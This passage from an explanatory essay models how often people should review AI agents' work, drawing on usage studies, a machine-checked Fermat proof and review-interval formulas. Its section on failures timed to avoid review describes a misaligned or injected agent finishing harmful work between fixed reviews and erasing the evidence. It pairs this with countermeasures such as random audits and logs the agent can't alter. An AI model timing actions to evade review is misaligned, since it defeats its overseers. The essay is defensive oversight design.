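None of these figures measures how long people actually leave agents alone. The best data on this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. It measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. A turn is close to an unattended run, although users may watch it or approve individual actions during it.

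The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggested that experienced users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work, and that the product was also improving.

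As users gained experience, they moved from approving every action to watching for trouble. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. But they may have been attempting harder tasks, and Claude Code requires approval by default, so some of the change may only reflect people learning to alter the settings.

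Interruptions are an unreliable sign of agent error. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 36%, the agent was slow or doing too much, the user had enough help or wanted to take over the next step, or the requirements had changed. A completion rate like OpenAI's, which excludes every run with an intervention, will therefore understate what agents could do alone.

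Claude Code also ended many runs itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic warned that these stops don't always come at the right moments. Still, a well-timed question can prevent an early misunderstanding that would make later steps useless.

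Anthropic concluded that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic compared the longest turns, which lasted about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, but noted that the two aren't directly comparable.

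Most of that contrast comes from comparing human working time with agent running time. At the sixfold speed assumed for the trading firm's agent, five hours of human work takes about 50 minutes, close to the longest turns. The typical turn, 45 seconds, corresponds to 4.5 minutes of human work, and on METR's curve Opus 4.5 has a 97% chance of completing a task that long. A user who wants that much reliability would be right to keep turns short. The overhang is large for a user who accepts a 50% chance of success, but there may be none for one who needs 97%. Turns may also be short because people mostly ask for small things.

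People have since delegated much bigger jobs. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's agent, Codex. They found that the share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) puts that share at 25.6%. The figure relies on a model's estimates of task length. It includes anyone who made even one such request among hundreds of small ones, whether or not the agent completed the long task.

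Running several agents at once also increases the time each one spends alone. In the week before 11 June 2026, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents working simultaneously at some point. About two-thirds of users elsewhere never had more than one running at a time. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee ran agents for a total of 2.5 hours, while those at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. These totals combine all of a person's agents, so they don't show how long any single run lasted. But a person who divides their attention equally among five agents leaves each one unwatched for four-fifths of the time, however reliable it is.

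Long runs can be low-risk if the agent can't do lasting damage. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models and classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 900-step job would still include about seven irreversible actions. The number can vary widely between agents, from none for one that edits drafts to what might be hundreds for one that answers customers.

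### Eleven days on one theorem

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents directed by one researcher worked for 11 days on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, far longer than almost any run in the usage data. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the agents' version, which is the first complete one that a computer can check. It has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs.

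The reasoning behind the half-life model implies that this had almost no chance of success. If one wrong theorem could ruin the proof and nothing caught mistakes, a 50% chance of success would require an error rate of about one in 42,600 theorems, and agents make mistakes far more often than that.

Lean changes the problem by checking every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof and the agent has to try again. Other agents can then build on accepted theorems without inheriting a hidden error. In the recovery model's terms, a mistake can waste an agent's time without spreading to the shared work.

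When a checker catches each mistake, the number of failed attempts grows in proportion to the length of the job. If each attempt at an intermediate theorem had an independent 10% chance of success, the 29,500 theorems would take about 295,000 attempts, and twice as many theorems would take twice as many. Without a checker, doubling the number of theorems would square the already near-zero chance of getting everything right.

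Lean doesn't check that a statement means what its author intended, so people need to confirm that the final statement, which fits on one line, and the definitions it uses are right. They don't need to check the intermediate statements, because Lean won't accept a proof of a false one, and a true but irrelevant one does no harm. Lean itself can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since patched, that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear valid.

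A checker also doesn't keep a team of agents organised, so a long run can fail even if the checker never accepts an error. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) describes early attempts that failed because agents lost track of what others had done and duplicated one another's work. The solution was a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and showed which pieces were ready to work on.

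The 11 days were not one unattended run, because the researcher was involved. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment that came closer, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. They had an easier start, with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof. Software also supervised them throughout, with a classifier checking every command and file edit before it ran and a separate monitor reviewing the team's actions. Even so, people left these agents alone for about 38 times as long as the longest Claude Code turns.

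The trading firm can't copy this arrangement in full. Its nearest equivalent to Lean is a set of tests, which catch only the faults someone thought to test for. The firm also can't state in one line what correct risk code should do, so an agent can pass every test and still have misunderstood the job. Later work then builds on the faults the tests miss.

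## How to set the interval between human check-ins

Because tests miss faults, someone at the trading firm still has to review the agent's work, and the firm has to decide how often. The agent's supervisor planned a review every hour and a half. The agent works six times as fast as a human, so it does nine human-hours of work between reviews. With a half-life of 27 human-hours, it has a 79% chance of doing that work without a fatal error. Whether that is good enough depends on what a review costs and how much harm an error does before someone finds it.

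### Three rules

The rules below all start from the half-life model. Errors that the agent won't repair itself occur at a constant rate of *λ* per human-hour of work. For a half-life of *h* hours, *λ* is 0.69/*h*, or about 2.6% per hour for the agent with a 27-hour half-life. A review finds any such error and repairs the work. *x* is the amount of agent work between two reviews, in human-hours.

One approach is to pick a success rate *s* and keep every unattended stretch short enough to meet it. The longest allowed stretch is the agent's horizon at that success rate, which is *h* × ln *s* / ln 0.5 in the half-life model. For a 95% chance of success, the agent with a 27-hour half-life can do work that would take a human 2.0 hours, which takes the agent 20 minutes. The interval doubles if the half-life doubles.

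Suppose each stretch between reviews meets a 95% reliability target. A 27-hour job contains 13 or 14 such stretches, so the chance of at least one error is 50%. That chance would be the same without reviews, because in this model reviews limit how long an error lasts but don't make errors rarer. A reliability target doesn't account for this benefit.

The second rule does. Suppose a review costs *c* hours of the reviewer's time, and every human-hour of work the agent does after an error costs *w* hours to put right. Reviews cost *c*/*x* per hour of work. A stretch contains an error with probability of about *λx*, and on average the error comes halfway through, so *x*/2 hours of spoiled work follow it. The expected loss is *λwx*²/2 per stretch, or *λwx*/2 per hour of work. The total cost per hour is

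$$C(x) = \frac{c}{x} + \frac{\lambda w x}{2}$$

Setting the slope, −*c*/*x*² + *λw*/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

$$x = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda w}}$$

With a ten-minute review and a *w* of 1, the 27-hour agent should do about 3.6 human-hours of work between reviews. That takes 36 minutes if the agent works at six times human speed, or 24 minutes at nine times. Over the 27-hour job, the firm spends 1.25 hours on reviews and expects to lose another 1.25 hours to errors.

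The loss per stretch, *λwx*²/2, is the quadratic loss from imitation theory, but it grows with the square of the interval between reviews instead of the square of the whole job's length.

J. W. Young derived this square-root formula in 1974 for computers that save their work in case of a crash. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which analyses the training of a language model on 504 graphics processors, uses it to decide how often to save. *Every Activation Boosted* does the same calculation for another model. A crash is visible at once and destroys the work done since the last save, while an agent's error is hidden and spoils the work done until the next review. On average, either one wastes half an interval of work. Engineers who inspect railway tracks and drains for hidden faults face a similar trade-off. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) draws on their methods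 to schedule checks on AI agents.

The interval can be approximate, since doubling or halving the best value raises the total overhead by only 25%. In one phase of the training run, the interval between saves was 81.5 minutes, about 40% longer than the optimum, yet the expected overhead was 1.82% of running time, compared with a minimum of 1.72%. This tolerance helps because nobody knows an agent's error rate precisely.

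A firm can set the wrong interval if it uses a horizon measured on a different kind of work from its own. With the 2.2-hour horizon estimated earlier from OpenAI's internal research tasks, the best interval falls to about one human-hour of work, which takes the agent about ten minutes. The reviewer would then spend as long reviewing as the agent spends working.

The value of *w* matters just as much. Setting it to 1 treats the loss of an hour's work as equal to the loss of an hour of the reviewer's time. If the only loss is the time spent waiting for the agent to redo the work at six times human speed, *w* is 1/6 and the best interval rises to 8.8 human-hours, or 88 minutes by the clock, which is almost exactly what the firm had planned. But if the reviewer can't tell where the error began and has to throw away the whole stretch, each error wastes a full interval of work instead of half.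 With a *w* of 1, the best interval is then 2.5 human-hours.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the version in which a failed check discards all work since the last passed check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps and got about 5% of steps wrong, while a program checked the result at regular intervals. The formula correctly predicted which of the tested intervals would require the least work: 4 steps when a check took as much work as one step, 8 when it took as much as four, and 16 when it took as much as sixteen. This was much easier than reviewing risk code, though, because the program never missed an error and the steps were all of one kind.

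The third rule is for damage that spreads. Suppose the agent's faulty code produces a wrong figure, every further hour of work adds another report that relies on it, and every such report goes on causing harm. The total harm then grows roughly with the square of the time since the error. This is worse than the worst case in imitation theory, where each step can cost only so much. If an error that has lasted *u* hours costs *vu*², its average cost when a review finds it is *vx*²/3. The total cost per hour and the best interval become

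$$C(x) = \frac{c}{x} + \frac{\lambda v x^2}{3}, \qquad x = \left(\frac{3c}{2\lambda v}\right)^{1/3}$$

The table applies all three rules to the 27-hour agent, with a ten-minute review and with *w* and *v* both equal to 1.

| Rule | Agent work between reviews | Clock time at six times human speed | If the horizon doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% success in each stretch | 2.0 human-hours | 20 minutes | 2 times as long |
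| Work after an error is lost | 3.6 human-hours | 36 minutes | 1.41 times as long |
| Damage spreads | 2.1 human-hours | 21 minutes | 1.26 times as long |

Longer horizons therefore reduce supervision less than they seem to. If horizons grow tenfold, the interval grows tenfold under the first rule but only 3.2-fold under the second and 2.2-fold under the third. A firm that always gives its agent jobs as long as the agent's horizon would then need 3.2 times as many reviews per job as before under the second rule and 4.6 times as many under the third.

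### Early checks and restarts

If the hazard rate is constant and every review costs the same, reviews should be evenly spaced. If the rate falls as the job goes on, reviews should start close together and then spread out. For example, with a Weibull shape of 0.6, which means a falling rate, the interval is 2.4 human-hours one hour into the job and 4.7 human-hours near its end.

The same schedule makes sense if the rate only appears to fall because some jobs are easy and others hard. In the earlier example, half the jobs had 0.1 failures per hour and half had one per hour. A supervisor who can't tell whether a job is easy or hard should check after about 47 minutes of human work. If reviews find no failures in the first four hours, the job is almost certainly easy, and the best interval is about 1 hour 40 minutes.

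Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, reach a similar schedule for a different reason. They assume that each review takes more work than the last, because the reviewer has more to read, and prove that the gaps between reviews should then never shrink. If all reviews take the same amount of work, their model gives nearly even spacing.

A test of this used language models in place of the human reviewers. An agent built a web page in ten stages, with three reviews, and other models scored the page out of 10.

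| Stages reviewed | Quality | Reading cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 7.0 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 7.6 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 6.6 | 24 |

Reviewing at stages 1, 3 and 6 gave about the same quality as nearly even spacing, given standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3 and a sample of only ten pages. It also took a third less work by Luo and Ding's measure, which counts a review at stage 6 as six units because it assumes that the reviewer rereads everything. A reviewer who read only what had changed since the last review would do a quarter less, reading six stages instead of eight, because the last review comes two stages sooner. In a second test, on writing summaries of related research, having some review mattered much more than its timing, as all the schedules with reviews scored between 4.9 and 5.1, against 3.9 with none.

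Zhou and colleagues have better evidence for early checks. They had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game, and repair the agents' mistakes. Each person did some tasks with checks along the way and others with a check only at the end. Checks along the way cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The study of multi-agent systems found that errors in real agents' failed runs also tend to come early. But nearly every task in Zhou and colleagues' experiment contained an error. With a reliable agent, most of the extra checks would find nothing, and the time saved would shrink or disappear.

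A review that finds an error may lead to a restart that erases the agent's memory of the job. The effect on the hazard rate depends on why the rate was falling. If it was falling because the agent was learning the job, a restart brings back the high early rate. In that case, an agent with a 27-hour horizon and a Weibull shape of 0.6 has a 50% chance of finishing a 27-hour job without a restart, but only a 7.5% chance if it restarts every hour. If the rate seemed to fall only because hard jobs fail early, a restart doesn't change it, because the job is as hard as before.

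So far, frequent restarts seem compatible with good results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, split each task into subtasks and gave each one to an agent with an empty memory. A second agent inspected the results but could not change them, and a third recorded what the inspections confirmed. With the same underlying model, success rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on one benchmark and from 69.7% to 77.2% on another. The inspections and the record may account for all of the gain, so restarts could still do some harm, but any harm was smaller than the benefit of the rest of the system. A firm that restarts its agent should at least give it a checked summary of the work so far.

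### When reviews miss errors

The rules assume that a review finds every error. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve people to judge finished work by Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized this 39%, 52% or 65% of the time, depending on how the screen presented the agent's work. The sample was small and the tasks differed between displays, but 50% is a reasonable figure to try for the share of errors a review catches.

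If each review finds an error with probability *d*, independently of earlier reviews, an error survives an average of (1 − *d*)/*d* reviews. The spoiled work grows from *x*/2 to *x*(1/*d* − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

$$x = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda w}}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{2-d}}$$

When *d* is 50%, an error spoils three times as much work. The best interval falls from 3.6 human-hours to 2.1, and the expected overhead for the 27-hour job rises from 2.5 hours to 4.3.

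If the reviewer's misses aren't random, the advice reverses and the firm should review less often. Suppose half of all errors are easy to see and the other half are invisible to this reviewer however often they look. More reviews won't catch the invisible half, so only the visible half should affect the schedule, and the best interval rises to 5.1 human-hours. The firm would do better to spend the time it saves on a different kind of check.

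Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results suggest that many misses are of this second kind. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. In an earlier test, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs it couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. Someone who doesn't know the price was a guess will probably accept it on a second look too. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

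Zhou and colleagues found that people took 38% less time per check when they had less work to look through, which suggests that part of the review time grows with the amount of work. That part takes the same total time however the firm divides the work, so *c* should include only the fixed part, such as remembering what the job was about. If four of the ten minutes are fixed, the best interval is 2.3 human-hours instead of 3.6.

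### Actions that cannot be undone

Even very frequent check-ins can't prevent the harm from a payment that the firm can't recall, because the harm is done before anyone reviews it. A person has to approve irreversible actions like this in advance. Magentic-UI works this way, and Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions even when the agent is very reliable.

Asking for approval is worthwhile when the chance that the action is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer notices, times the harm it would do, outweighs the time it takes to ask. If 1% of payments are wrong, the reviewer catches half of those, and each approval takes a minute, asking is worthwhile when a wrong payment does more harm than losing 200 minutes of the reviewer's time. A 900-step job would contain about seven irreversible actions at the rate Anthropic measured across its customers' agents,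 so approving all of them would take about seven minutes.

Wang and colleagues point out that an agent restored to a saved state may repeat actions it has already taken, including payments. Ordinary software avoids this by giving each request a fixed label, so that the bank can ignore a duplicate. But an agent writes its request anew each time, and the new label may not match the old one. The agent therefore needs a record, stored outside its memory, of the requests it has already sent, and it has to check that record after every restart.

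Preventing irreversible actions is often easier than supervising them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website where agents can only propose changes. They can't publish a page or write to the live database, so their mistakes stay in a draft until someone accepts it.

### Failures timed to avoid review

All three rules also assume that the timing of errors doesn't depend on the review schedule. That assumption fails if an agent pursues a goal its users don't share, or if an attacker has planted instructions in a file it reads. If harmful work always starts just after a review, it lasts a full interval instead of half of one on average, which only doubles the loss. The more serious problem is that an agent that knows when the next review is due can finish the work and remove the evidence first, so reviews at any fixed interval will miss harmful work that takes less time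 than the interval and leaves no trace.

Unpredictable reviews give some protection. If reviews come at random but at the same average rate, there is a 39% chance that one will interrupt an action that takes half the average interval. However, honest mistakes last longer, because random reviews sometimes leave long gaps. Even at its best average interval, a fully random schedule costs 41% more than a regular one under the second rule. A firm can keep most of its reviews regular and add a few random ones. It can also store the log of the agent's actions where the agent can't alter it.

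### How many reviews people can do

An agent that works around the clock at six times human speed does 144 human-hours of work a day. With a ten-minute review after every 3.6 human-hours of work, it needs 40 reviews a day, which take nearly seven hours in total. One person could do that much reviewing in a day, but the reviews would come every 36 minutes, day and night, so supervising even one agent would take more than one person.

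Someone who runs five agents through an eight-hour day would need to do 67 reviews at the best interval, which would take 11 hours. If that person can spend only four hours on reviews, each agent does ten human-hours of work between reviews, with a 23% chance of an error in each stretch. The total cost per hour of work is then 57% higher than at the best interval. Reviewers who can't keep up should make each agent's interval proportional to one over the square root of *λw*, so an agent whose errors cost nine times as much gets three times as many reviews.

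*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer roughly doubled, and so did the number each reviewer had to handle. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting.

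Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the number of later fixes. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, the human reviews may have been catching little, or some faults may not have been found yet. The study by He and colleagues covered reviews of finished changes, not check-ins during a run, but reviewers face the same pressure in both.

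Under this pressure, the formula for imperfect reviews can make the overload worse. If overload cuts a reviewer's detection rate from 80% to 50%, the formula shortens the best interval from 2.9 human-hours to 2.1, which means about 40% more reviews for someone who already has too many. At that point the firm needs fewer agents, more reviewers or checks that take less effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that a person in the loop achieves little if they see too little, arrive too late, lack the resources to check properly or have no authority to stop the work.

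### Fixed intervals and triggers

A review can also start when something happens: a test fails, the agent reports that it is unsure, or it repeats the same action. If triggers catch a share *g* of errors as soon as they occur, only the rest have to wait for a scheduled review, and the best interval grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-g}}$$

If tests catch three-quarters of errors, the interval doubles from 3.6 to 7.2 human-hours. Under the second rule, the agent's horizon would have to grow fourfold to double the interval.

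An agent's own checks can show when to add a human review, but a clean result is not a good reason to skip a scheduled one. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through a command line. The agents checked their finished solutions more than 99% of the time. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time, so a firm that sent a reviewer each time would waste few visits. But when a check found nothing wrong, the solution was correct only about 52% of the time.

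A firm also can't count on agents to keep checking their work. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) followed agents through a series of tasks and found that they checked their work in 83% of their first ten tasks and 68% of later ones. Agents that had checked more often were somewhat less likely to get the next task wrong, even after controlling for the model and the task. The study was observational, so checking may not have caused the difference.

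Other triggers use information beyond the agent's own opinion. Wang and colleagues had a language model read the logs of their 95 failed runs and judge which kinds of control could have caught the error. It judged that an independent judge that read the evidence the agent had ignored could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, a rule for stopping stalled runs in 40%, and human review in 33%. Nobody reran the agents with these controls in place to test those judgements.

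One error is also a reason to look for others, because errors tend to cluster, either because one leads to another or because the job is hard. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to open a file at the wrong location after an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already inspected code that contained it. The paper models the supervisor's choice, after the first incident, between taking over, checking more closely and letting the agent continue. If an error means that the hazard rate is probably ten times higher than the supervisor thought, the second rule cuts the interval from 3.6 human-hours to 1.1 until the agent has a clean record again.

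A scheduler can combine all of these. *FastHarness* (2026), designed for robots, calls for a review when a run starts, when the robot is recovering from an error, when the situation is unfamiliar, or when a monitor gives a warning. Otherwise, it uses a scheduled interval and random audits. It estimates reliability cautiously from past reviews of the same stage of the task. Ten successes in ten reviews count as a reliability of only 72%, and a hundred in a hundred as 96%.

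There is little evidence on how much better triggers work than a fixed interval. Zhou and colleagues compared scheduled checks with a single check at the end, Luo and Ding compared fixed schedules with one another, and Zhao and colleagues used a program instead of a human reviewer. None tested triggers against a fixed interval with human reviewers. The case for combining triggers with scheduled checks is that they catch different errors. Triggers respond quickly to visible trouble, while scheduled checks can catch errors that agents miss. In Rahman and colleagues' study, agents caught their own mistakes only about one time in seven when nothing was visibly broken.

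The trading firm also has to decide what the agent should do if nobody is there to review its work. If the firm's tests catch three-quarters of errors, the first scheduled review of the Friday job is due at 7:12 in the evening, when the supervisor is at home. The software could pause the agent until Monday, but that would delay the job by a weekend. If the agent is working on a separate copy of the code and can't make payments or access the client database, it is better to let it finish. At worst, the supervisor will have to discard four and a half hours of computing. If the agent can make payments or access the database, it should wait for the review.
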